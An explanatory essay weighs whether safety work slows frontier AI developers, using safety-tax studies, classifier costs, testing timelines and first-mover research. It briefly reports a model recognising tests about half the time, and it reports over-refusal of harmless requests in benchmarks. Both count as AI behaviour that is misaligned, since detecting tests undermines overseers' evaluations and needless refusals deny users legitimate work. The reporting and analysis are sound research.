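# Speed versus safety in AI development: whether the trade-off is real

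## The claim and the words used to state it

The speed–safety trade-off in artificial intelligence (AI) is the claim that a developer who spends more time on safety falls behind one who spends less. People mostly make this claim about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Safety work here means the training, testing, security and monitoring that make harm from a model less likely or less severe. For example, a developer might spend a week trying to trick a new model into explaining how to make nerve gas. Executives cite the trade-off to explain why they will not slow down alone, while their critics cite it as the reason to make them slow down.

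The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) presents the claim as a finding, under the heading "Competition intensifies speed-versus-safety trade-offs". The report draws on more than 100 experts and on advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues argue that a firm that invests heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage against firms that put speed first, and that a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Governments may face the same choice if they think other countries have no comparable safety rules. The heading is firmer than the text beneath it, which mostly describes what "may" happen.

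Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has told investors much the same. On 26 October 2026 it filed its S-1, the disclosure document an American company files before selling shares to the public. Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes the filing's warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Such filings list almost anything that might go wrong. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that sprawling lists are common. The warning is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic thinks these losses are possible, but it gives little indication of how large they would be.

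In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and argues that frontier developers must outpace their competitors to profit from that spending.

### How developers make and sell a model

Developers start work on a model by gathering text, images and other material from across the internet, removing duplicates and converting the rest into a form the model can learn from. Safety work can start at this stage too. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers have shown that filtering the data can keep a model from acquiring some dangerous knowledge, for instance about biological threats.

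Pre-training comes next and uses most of the computing power. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections (the weights) when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Security matters a great deal at this stage because a thief who copies the weights has the model.

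Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers train it further on selected examples and reward the outputs they want. The same methods can teach a model to write better code and to refuse a request for help with a poison, which is one reason the cost of safety is hard to determine from a company's accounts.

Developers alternate between post-training and tests until the model meets their specification. Some tests measure skill, and others look for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack. In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as attackers and look for weaknesses. However, Luisa Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, recounts that OpenAI's model Astra could tell around half the time that it was in a test. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognises is weak evidence of good behaviour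 elsewhere, so an extra month of testing may provide less assurance than one might expect.

After that the company puts the model to use. Its own staff may work with it before any customer does, and Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. Customers get access through a product such as ChatGPT or through an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send requests to the model. Safety work at this stage includes filters that block harmful requests and answers, checks on who the customers are, and staged release, in which the company gives access in steps as evidence about safety comes in. For example, a company might give fifty security firms access before everyone else. After release, staff watch for misuse and close offending accounts. Some developers publish the weights for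 anyone to download, after which they can't monitor every use or take the model back.

### Speed of what?

"Fast" can describe three things, and the debate conflates them. Speed of research is how quickly a developer produces more capable models. Speed of internal use is how soon its staff start using a new model, including to build the next one. Speed of public release is how soon customers get the model.

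Anthropic slowed research, internal use and public release in 2026, and Tech Trenches usefully distinguishes the three. The company moved the start of a pre-training run from November to January, promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable, and held back the release of its Mythos model from February to June. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic kept releasing products despite the late training run, with new models in September and November. That is a fair point about revenue, but it doesn't show that research continued at the same pace.

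The speeds can even move in opposite directions. A company that keeps a model from customers loses sales, but its research may speed up if it uses the model in-house. This effect is no longer minor. Rodriguez cites OpenAI's estimate that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) do about three days of work for every day that its human researchers do. She also makes the converse point that developers could stop building more powerful systems tomorrow and everybody could go on using the chatbots they have.

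Delaying a model's public release does a lot to prevent misuse by customers, who cannot use the model until then. The delay does not in itself prevent theft, because hackers can steal the model as soon as it exists.

### Three positions

Those who regard the trade-off as a real constraint argue from how competitors respond when one company does less safety work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes one developer cutting its testing to release sooner and the others doing the same to keep up. In the end, all of them do less safety work than they would like, while their order in the race stays about the same. Rodriguez adds that a company that hesitates could lose customers, investors and the best researchers. She points out that OpenAI said in its safety framework in 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. This position explains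 why executives who say they want the industry to slow down keep going, which otherwise looks like hypocrisy.

Supporters of the claim sometimes drop a qualification. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says the pressure undermines safety "when speed provides decisive advantages", and whether speed does provide them is an open question. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a harsher version of the claim when he told Mills that he does not believe anyone can scale AI safely. If he is right, even a well-funded safety team working at full speed would not be enough, and debating how much testing to do misses the problem.

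The opposite camp holds that the trade-off is mostly false because safety is a competitive necessity. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* treats safety as part of making the product work, describing it as "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts". People don't rely on systems they distrust, and a disaster would hurt the whole industry. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, expected developers to want to avoid "an AI Three Mile Island", a reference to the 1979 American reactor accident, for fear of a backlash from the public and regulators. Another participant expected firms to release models even when they knew internally that outsized harm was probable.

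*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the most developed account of how safety might benefit a company commercially. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls it a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and the media. Amodei has an interest in the matter, but the mechanism is plausible. He also says that competition's "race to the bottom" is very real, and that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. A trade-off that loses a company revenue is not mostly false. Amodei defends a milder view, that the trade-off exists and a leading company can shrink it by example.

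In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic runs two races at once, one towards better safety practice and one towards more powerful AI, and draws its rivals into both. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers safety at the "top" still far from adequate. Amodei partly agrees, conceding that the method works best for the company in front and that being in front accelerates the field.

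A third group thinks the question is badly put, because a choice between fast and safe leaves out other courses of action. The headline of 吕's (2026) article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *保安全还是保速度？* ("Protect safety or protect speed?"), presents the two-way choice, but 吕 ends by suggesting that the coming dispute may be over who writes the safety standards and who has the power to call a pause. Rodriguez describes some options in between. Regulators could let developers go ahead until a model shows a dangerous ability and then demand proof that the company can control it, or they could cap the computing power that goes into a single model and raise the cap slowly. A participant in the expert survey proposed that developers jointly own an insurance company, police one another through it and share safety research.

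Most of these ideas require authority over every competitor. A cap on computing power is a common rule, meaning a limit or safety requirement that binds all competing developers. No company can impose one on its rivals. Governments therefore have more choices than the slogan implies, as do companies that act together. A single company with a finished model and a rival's launch due next week has fewer choices. Even 吕 lists as an open question which side to sacrifice when safety and competition do collide.

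### Four conditions

Much of this disagreement is about facts. The trade-off binds a company when caution would cost it more than caution would save it, and that depends on four conditions:

1. Safety work takes time or resources that speed needs.
2. A lead is valuable.
3. The company does not bear most of the harm.
4. Rivals will not slow down too.

The burden in the first condition is usually called the safety tax, or alignment tax. It is how much less useful a model is, or how much more computing power or time it needs, than the same model built without safety work. If a developer holds a finished model for four weeks of danger tests, and would otherwise have released it at once, the tax is four weeks. If its staff can run the same tests while post-training continues, the tax in time may be close to zero, although the tests still use people and chips.

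The second condition concerns first-mover advantage, the profit or power that a developer gains only by arriving before its rivals. If a bank builds its systems around the first model that can do the job, and then finds switching too expensive, the model's developer has such an advantage. Sales that the developer would still have made a month later do not count. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI, Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company can lose its place in six weeks when the field is that close, but the place may not be worth much if it changes hands every few months.

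Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people not involved in the decision an externality. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, which harms the victims in ways the developer does not pay for. The third condition depends on the share of harm borne, the fraction of the total damage from a failure that falls on the company that caused it. If a failure does $10 billion of damage and the company loses $1 billion in fines, compensation and lost business, its share is one tenth. Nobody knows how high courts will set that share for AI. Harm is often hard to trace to one design choice, and responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the firms that build on it and the users.

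Tail risk makes the third condition harder to judge. A tail risk is a harm that is very unlikely in any one year but very large if it happens, such as a model helping a small group start a pandemic. A company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so under any liability law it would cover only a small share of damage on that scale. Years without an accident would also be weak evidence that the danger is small.

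吕 notes that if some companies or countries slow down, the rest are free to carry on. Anthropic seems to plan on that assumption. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the filing as a commitment to let outside evaluators into the company whatever others do, while leaving any real slowing of the frontier until the whole industry joins in. Game-theory models differ on whether a rival's restraint reassures a company or tempts it to race ahead.

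Each condition can hold or fail without the others, so researchers can check them separately. They can count the weeks and chips that safety work uses, compare the profits of early and late entrants, add up what companies lost after harmful launches, and watch what competitors do when one developer slows down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a mathematical model, similarly splits the pressure to race into the contest between firms, the externality of a shared hazard, and discounting, which is the preference for having benefits sooner. Discounting is worth adding to the list because an impatient developer would hurry even without rivals.

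Whether speed and safety conflict also depends on the setting. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) grants that competition can lead to less evaluation and earlier deployment, but says that liability, coordination and the value of reliable systems can change the outcome from case to case. The trade-off can also differ between kinds of speed. A two-week wait before internal use may slow research without customers noticing, while a month of extra tests before public release may reduce sales but leave research unaffected.

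## What safety work costs in time, computing power and usefulness

The safety tax can take four forms: a less useful model, more computing power, more calendar time and more staff. These are hard to convert into one another. A company with idle chips and a rival's launch due next week will use more computing power to save days, while a company that is turning customers away for lack of chips will not. Most published measurements are of usefulness, because academics can measure that on models whose weights anyone can download, but they can't see how much time safety work takes inside a company.

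### Usefulness

In the best-known early result, safety training made a model more useful. OpenAI's GPT-3 continued text fluently but often didn't do what its user wanted. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI fixed much of this. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, most of which came from real customers, and ranked the model's own attempts. OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings, then trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scored highly. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, produced InstructGPT. Raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (roughly, weights) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days, a unit of computing work, which is under 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3.

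The technique helped both sales and safety, largely because it made the model better at doing what customers asked. InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 when working from a supplied text, and it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt told it to be respectful. Without that instruction, the advantage on toxicity disappeared. When a prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3, because a model that follows instructions better also follows harmful ones better. The technique therefore improved safety without separate safety work only for harms that customers themselves wanted to avoid.

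InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading and translation, which Ouyang and colleagues called an alignment tax. They removed most of this loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on two reading tests and on translation.

Safety training again reduced accuracy in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe replies, testing two datasets separately. DirectRefusal gave each question a short stock thought and a flat refusal, while SafeChain contained long reasoning. They then measured accuracy in mathematics and graduate-level science, and counted harmful answers to 1,000 new questions. DirectRefusal cut harmful answers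 from 60.4% to 0.8% but also cut average accuracy from 63.4% to 32.5%. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only seven points but left harmful answers at 30.8%.

DirectRefusal training halved the model's accuracy, but this doesn't settle the argument. The training took ten minutes on eight chips and used examples in which the model barely thinks before answering, so some loss in mathematics was to be expected. Huang and colleagues also noticed that SafeChain lowered another model's score on the science test by only one point. The SafeChain text came from a larger relative of that model, and they guessed that safety data does less damage when it resembles the model's own writing.

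Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They had a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters rewrite the safety data in its own words, discarded the rewrites that rambled, and trained the model on the rest. The table gives the model's average accuracy on four reasoning tests and its rate of harmful answers.

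| Safety data | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.8% | 55.1% |
| DirectRefusal, as written | 18.5% | 1.2% |
| DirectRefusal, reworded | 48.7% | 1.9% |
| STAR-1, as written | 40.7% | 17.1% |
| STAR-1, reworded | 44.1% | 4.8% |
| R1-ACT, as written | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| R1-ACT, reworded | 42.3% | 39.9% |

Rewording recovered 30 points with DirectRefusal but only three with STAR-1, and in every case the model still reasoned worse than it had before. In another method, *ThinkSafe* (2026), the model writes its own safety examples from scratch. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that training a small add-on to the weights, instead of changing all of them, kept reasoning close to the original at comparable safety.

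In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) report almost no loss of reasoning ability after training on safety and reasoning tasks together. Each training step adjusts the model's weights, and the adjustment for safety sometimes undoes part of the adjustment for reasoning. Where that happened, they removed the conflicting part of the safety adjustment. For example, if the safety adjustment pointed north-west and the reasoning adjustment pointed east, they kept only the northward part of the safety adjustment. A 7-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8, while its safety score rose from 44 to 93 out of 100.

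The safety training also made the model overcautious. On tests made of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, it refused 47.7% of the time, up from 4.7% before the training. Extra training on harmless requests brought this down to 22.3%. The safety scores reported with the 64.8 suggest that it belongs to the version that refused nearly half of these questions. If so, much of the loss in usefulness had shifted from wrong answers to refusals.

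Researchers haven't settled whether some loss is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as an unavoidable loss, and notes that a slight loss remained even after researchers applied methods to reduce it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that the studies measure different things under different training methods, and concludes that they don't justify assuming a loss. *EvalSafetyGap* has the stronger argument. The wording of the training data can move the result by 30 points, so most of the loss researchers have measured comes from crude methods. The studies also used small open models that academics trained in one short extra stage. Frontier developers can put far more effort into combining safety with the rest of training, and they rarely publish the comparison.

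In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) uses an economic model which assumes that further safety work requires more data and money but does not make the AI system less useful. The avoidable cost of accidents in the model is *b*/*n*^β, where *n* is the number of safety examples, *b* is how costly poor safety training is, and β is how easily the system learns. If β is one half, halving this cost takes four times as many examples, and quartering it takes sixteen times as many. The expense of safety work can therefore rise steeply even when customers notice no difference. Tsoy limits the model to lower-impact errors, such as unqualified legal advice from a travel agency's chatbot, and excludes catastrophic risks.

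Needless refusals most hurt people whose honest work sounds dangerous. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 protein-design prompts in matched sets of three. Each set posed similar tasks for three kinds of target: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, and a toxin or other tightly controlled agent. Refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. In an automated chain of laboratory software, one refusal stops every later step.

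Refusing more prompts did not make a model better at telling the riskiest ones from the harmless ones. Grok 4.20 was best at this but ranked only seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse at it than its predecessors and refused no more of the risky prompts. A weakness of this measure is that it counts refusing the riskiest prompts as a success, even though they too had a legitimate research setting.

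*BioFirewall* (2026) similarly compares how two models from one company screen protein sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83% of toxins and 38% of harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% of toxins and 7% of harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 therefore refused toxins about as often as Sonnet 5, but refused harmless sequences less than a fifth as often.

### Computing power and staff

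Some filters that block harmful requests and answers are themselves models, known as safeguard classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, found that Anthropic's version raised the computing needed to run the guarded model by 23.7%, and refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The guarded system refused over 95% of attempts to get round its safeguards, compared with 14% without the classifiers. These figures improved on an earlier prototype, which Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes as having high rates of both needless refusals and extra computing.

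The 23.7% increase in computing is an added expense for a company with spare chips, but a company with none would have to serve about a fifth fewer requests. Sharma and colleagues considered the system practical to deploy. A year later, however, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on its successor, described the same costs as having "limited the deployment viability" of the original.

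Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the successor needs roughly 1% extra computing and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, or one in 2,000. Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages. The first stage checks all traffic but needs very little computing, because it reuses numbers the model has already computed while writing its answer. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a classifier that needs more computing. The first stage can raise many false alarms because they only trigger the second check. The abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* claims a 40-fold saving, but relative to a compute-heavy intermediate design.

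The company took these measurements on its own product. The one-in-2,000 figure is an average over everyone who used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one month, few of whom were chemists. Even so, a fall from 23.7% to about 1% in roughly a year is hard to reconcile with the idea that this kind of protection must slow a company down.

Staff time is harder to price. The first classifier paper has about 40 authors, and Anthropic invited 405 outsiders to try to break the prototype, for bounties of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the outsiders spent about 4,700 hours on this, or two and a half years of one person's full-time work. A rich company can easily pay for that many hours, but it can't as easily replace researchers who would otherwise be making the next model more capable. The moves of staff and computing power to safety in 2026 therefore matter more than their cost in salaries.

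### Calendar time

The public evidence on testing times is poor and comes mostly from one newspaper investigation. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time allowed for safety tests from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that evaluators had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 and sometimes less than a week with newer models.

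Testing can get shorter without getting worse, because software can run overnight what once took people weeks. But *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the newspaper's eight sources also described testing as less thorough, with fewer resources, which automation alone wouldn't explain.

The clearest case from 2026 points away from testing that lasts only days. According to the Tech Trenches post, Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June, though it may not have spent all four months testing. Comparable figures for other 2026 models are scarce, so it is hard to tell whether testing for only days was a low point or has become normal.

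How far a week of tests delays a launch depends mostly on when the tests can start. While a model is still in training, its developers can write test questions, recruit red-teamers, secure the servers and build the classifiers. They can also catch some problems early by running automated tests on unfinished versions. They can't do the final check early, because post-training changes behaviour too much. The model that Huang and colleagues studied gave harmful answers to 16.7% of test questions before its reasoning training and 60.4% afterwards, so a reassuring result from the earlier version would have been very little evidence that the later one was safe.

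Even safety tests on the final weights may not delay a release, because the company can run them while it sets up servers, writes documentation and briefs customers. If that other work takes three weeks, two weeks of testing adds no delay, but five weeks would delay the release by two.

This arithmetic assumes that the model passes. If it fails after two weeks, the repair takes one, and the developers then repeat the whole test, the total is five weeks, and they couldn't have planned for the extra three. The pressure to skip the repeat is strongest at this point, when the product is finished and the release date is set. Staged release also takes time that more chips can't shorten. A developer that wants to know what fifty security firms do with a model over a month has to wait a month.

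### Speed and stability in ordinary software

A well-known reply from software engineers is that good teams are both faster and more reliable. This claim rests largely on surveys by DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme at Google Cloud. DORA measures speed by asking people who work in software how often their team releases changes and how long a change takes to reach users. It measures stability by asking how often a release causes a failure and how long the team takes to recover. In most years, the teams that did well on speed also did well on stability.

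The usual explanation is that quick teams make small changes, which are easier to check. When one breaks something, the team can find the fault and undo the change within the hour.

The pattern holds less well for teams that use AI. DORA's 2024 edition estimated that a 25% rise in a team's use of AI was associated with a 1.5% fall in delivery speed and a 7.2% fall in stability. Its researchers suspected that this was because AI made it easy to write large changes. The 2025 edition, *State of AI-assisted Software Development*, drew on nearly 5,000 respondents and found that AI use was now associated with faster delivery but still with less stability. Anyone who wants to use AI to build AI quickly therefore has less reason for confidence than the slogan suggests.

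DORA's older finding wouldn't settle the matter for frontier models anyway. It is a correlation from a survey, and a well-run team with good tools may be fast and reliable without either quality causing the other. More importantly, it covers failures that a team notices and reverses, such as a faulty update, and not irreversible ones such as the theft of model weights or the release of a pathogen.

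Rare harms also seldom show up in such records. If each release carried a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster, a company could make 1,000 releases and have a 37% chance of seeing no disasters. Its managers would then have good reason to think that their quick process was safe. The software habit of taking small, reversible steps does carry over to AI, and a developer that keeps its weights private and widens access gradually is doing something similar.

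### Which safety work slows a developer down

Safety work can be sorted by whether a developer would do it even with no concern for outsiders. Developers would train models on human feedback anyway. They would also teach models to invent fewer facts and to stop refusing legitimate requests from biologists, because customers want these things, though how much customers will pay for reliability is a separate question. In this kind of work, speed and safety mostly don't conflict. InstructGPT shows the limit, because a model that follows instructions better is also more useful to a customer who wants something harmful.

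Some other safety work does little for the typical customer but is no longer much of a burden. The later classifiers are the best example. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes another, in which developers add synthetic text about well-behaved AI to their existing pre-training data. This needs no new algorithm, and the measured effect on general ability was marginal. *Alignment Pretraining* argues that developers are more likely to adopt safety methods that add little complexity and sacrifice little capability. Ouyang and colleagues made much the same point in 2022. The classifiers were still among the burdensome measures in early 2025, and it took work to improve them. Protection against a new kind of danger may well start out burdensome too.

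Safety work delays a developer mainly when it has to wait for the finished model or for evidence from its use. This includes the final tests for dangerous abilities, repairs and repeat tests after a failure, staged release, and any pause before staff use a new model for research. Much of this work is meant to catch rare and severe harms, so customers seldom see the benefit. Better preparation can shorten most of these delays, but a developer whose model fails a test has to choose between repairing it and launching on time.

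## What being first is worth

A delay does a developer little harm if its rivals can't keep what they gain in the meantime. Business researchers have argued for decades about how much of an early lead a company keeps, mostly by studying ordinary products such as detergent and photocopiers.

### Where an early lead comes from

*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) describes three ways a pioneer can profit from arriving early. It may learn through practice to make the product better or more cheaply, or win a patent. It may buy up something scarce before anyone else wants it. Its customers may also find it expensive to switch to a later brand. Lieberman's later encyclopedia entry, *First Mover Advantage*, adds network effects, which make a product such as the telephone more valuable to each user as other people join.

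Latecomers have advantages too. They can copy what the pioneer paid to discover, and they can see which technology works before investing in it. If the technology changes abruptly, the pioneer may be slow to abandon a product that still sells. Lieberman notes that established firms often do better by waiting until the product has settled into a standard form, because they already have the factories and sales staff to serve a mass market. New firms seldom have these, so entering early may be their best option. He also thinks that a technical lead is hard to keep where technology changes fast, and that buying up scarce resources seldom gives a large advantage.

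### How often pioneers win

Studies from the 1980s made pioneering look very profitable. They found that pioneers held about 30% of their markets on average and that almost half were market leaders. Golder and Tellis (1993) argued in *Pioneer Advantage* that these results were largely due to how researchers had collected the data. The main database covered only surviving firms, so it left out pioneers that had gone bankrupt. It also relied on one person in each business to say whether it was "one of the pioneers", and about 52% of the firms counted themselves as pioneers.

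Golder and Tellis instead read books and magazines, many of them published when each market was new. In the 1960s, the business press described Howard Johnson's, not McDonald's, as the pioneer of restaurant franchising. An earlier study had named Miller Lite as the first light beer, but Trommer's Red Letter came 14 years before it. Golder and Tellis found that 47% of the pioneers in 36 product categories had failed, meaning the brand was no longer sold in that category. The average pioneer held 10% of its market, and 11% of pioneers were market leaders. Leaving out the failures raised the average share to 19%, so their omission accounts for about half the difference from the older figure. In markets that began after the Second World War, the typical pioneer led for five years.

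Firms that Golder and Tellis call early leaders, meaning those with the largest share when their market started to grow quickly, did much better. Over half still led their markets and only 8% had failed, although they had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years after it in the post-war markets. Firms can therefore enter years late and still win, but the figures don't show how likely a typical firm that waits is to do so, because Golder and Tellis picked these firms for having already won.

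The 47% figure also has critics. One told the Los Angeles Times (1996) that it was too high because many start-ups leave a market by selling themselves at a profit. Golder and Tellis, who measured market share rather than profit, had conceded that even a pioneer that later failed may have earned a good return while it had the market to itself.

Later research has not settled the question. Franco et al. (2009) note that 839 journal articles had neither proved nor refuted a first-mover advantage, and that pioneers with weak technology tend not to survive. Cause and effect are hard to separate because a skilful company may enter a market early and succeed without its early entry having helped.

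By The Standard's account, *The Half-Truth of First-Mover Advantage*, a 2005 article by Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla, argued that how long the advantage lasts depends on how fast the technology and the market change, and that slow change in both favours the pioneer. The fax machine shows how hard it is to keep a lead over a longer period. Xerox was the first to sell one, in 1964, but Sharp entered in 1982 and was the market leader by the time of Golder and Tellis's study. AI technology changes far faster than fax machines did, and demand for it is growing quickly, so on Suarez and Lanzolla's theory an early lead in AI should be hard to keep.

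### Early advantages in AI

Network effects look weak for AI models, since a chatbot doesn't become much more useful to you when your neighbour has it too. Law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, report that some industry commentators think users treat models as interchangeable and choose by price and convenience. Arbel and Tokson grant that there are good arguments on both sides. Even strong network effects might not protect a pioneer. Srinivasan, Lilien and Rangaswamy (2004), in *First In, First Out?*, studied 45 office products and consumer durables and found that network effects on average shortened the pioneer's survival, although the pattern differed for radically new and technology-intensive products.

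The evidence on switching costs is mixed. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's customers pay by usage, which makes it easier for them to move some of their work elsewhere. Five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the company warned that large customers could cut their spending or leave. But the investment-research site Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. That increase could reflect lock-in, or models that had become much more useful.

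Computing power is the clearest example of a scarce input. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. The German article *Anthropic-IPO* reports that the company attributed the loss mainly to buying $5 billion of computing power at short notice, for much more than it would have paid under long-term contracts. A company that had reserved enough chips earlier would have avoided much of that expense, but it could have done so without launching a model early.

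Large spending commitments can give a company a reason to hurry even if no rival is close. Anthropic has committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). About $70 billion of this falls due within 12 months, or $1.3 billion a week, and Anthropic must pay it whether or not its newest model is on sale. However, its older models keep bringing in money while it tests the new one.

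### Claude, Google's chatbot and ChatGPT

The best-known case of a developer giving up an early launch dates from 2022. Anthropic had a first version of Claude shortly before ChatGPT appeared but held it back for roughly six months, as Amodei described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Google also had a chatbot, LaMDA, which it had not opened to the general public. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and won an enormous audience. Google and Anthropic began releasing their chatbots the following March.

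Amodei said Anthropic waited because it was unsure how safe the new technology was and didn't want to start a race. The delay gave the company more time to study Claude, but OpenAI started the race anyway. Amodei says Anthropic arguably had a chance to "seize the ChatGPT moment" and that waiting had "real commercial consequences".

OpenAI has kept its advantage with the public. When Anthropic filed draft IPO papers in June 2026, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer told MediaPost that Claude had a solid base of business users but was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform" (*Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*).

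Anthropic's revenue gives a very different impression. The figures below come from its prospectus, as reported by Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) and The Tech Portal. American rules require a prospectus to include audited annual accounts, but figures for part of a year are usually unaudited.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $551 million |
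| 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion |
| January–June 2026 | $16.29 billion | $693 million |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $567 million |

OpenAI has not listed its shares, so figures for its revenue come from leaks and the company's own statements. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites a Reuters source who said in October that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $50 billion. Axios, also citing unnamed sources, had put it near $70 billion a few weeks earlier. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion, which would put it well ahead of OpenAI on the Reuters figure and about level on the Axios one. Amodei told Fortune (2026) in December 2025 that Anthropic's revenue might well pass OpenAI's within a year.

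Accounting makes Anthropic's position look somewhat better than it is. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) points out that Anthropic reports gross revenue, which inflates its figures compared with those of companies that report net revenue. If a cloud company sells $100 of Claude and keeps $20, Anthropic's gross revenue is $100 and its net revenue is $80. A first-mover advantage is also supposed to bring profit, which revenue doesn't measure, and nobody outside OpenAI has comparable figures for OpenAI's profits or losses.

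Still, Anthropic launched months late and was at least close to its rival four years later. A six-month delay doesn't have to ruin a company, though this one may still have done harm. Had Anthropic launched in the middle of 2022, it might have won ChatGPT's audience and still built its business selling to companies. Or the launch might have gone almost unnoticed. Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the American public that August, and it never became as popular as ChatGPT.

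Anthropic's revenue also grew largely through Claude Code, a programming assistant in a market that barely existed in 2022. We can learn little from that growth about what the company lost in other markets. The companies differed in money, staff and partners as well, so no one can attribute the gap between them, in either direction, to a six-month difference in timing.

The direct loss is easier to estimate. Anthropic earned $41 million in 2023, so six months of sales at that rate would have been worth about $20 million, less than 0.5% of its 2025 revenue. If the delay cost Anthropic much more than that, it was because OpenAI became the company most people associate with chatbots. Google was in a better position to follow, since it was the kind of established firm that Lieberman thinks is suited to entering second.

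### How long a technical lead lasts

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. It kept its methods secret, but Arbel and Tokson argue that competitors learned what mattered most to them from the release itself, which was that the approach worked at scale. Rivals could then concentrate on something they knew was possible. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, and published the weights.

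Knowledge spreads in other ways too. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Researchers change employers, and companies train models on the outputs of a rival's model, which is called distillation. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that three Chinese developers had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

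Followers also pay less. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that making a model of a given ability becomes about four times cheaper each year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million today would cost $25 million in a year. He added that leading developers were spending about ten times more each year because they put the savings, and more, into better models. Matching last year's leader therefore costs much less than matching this year's.

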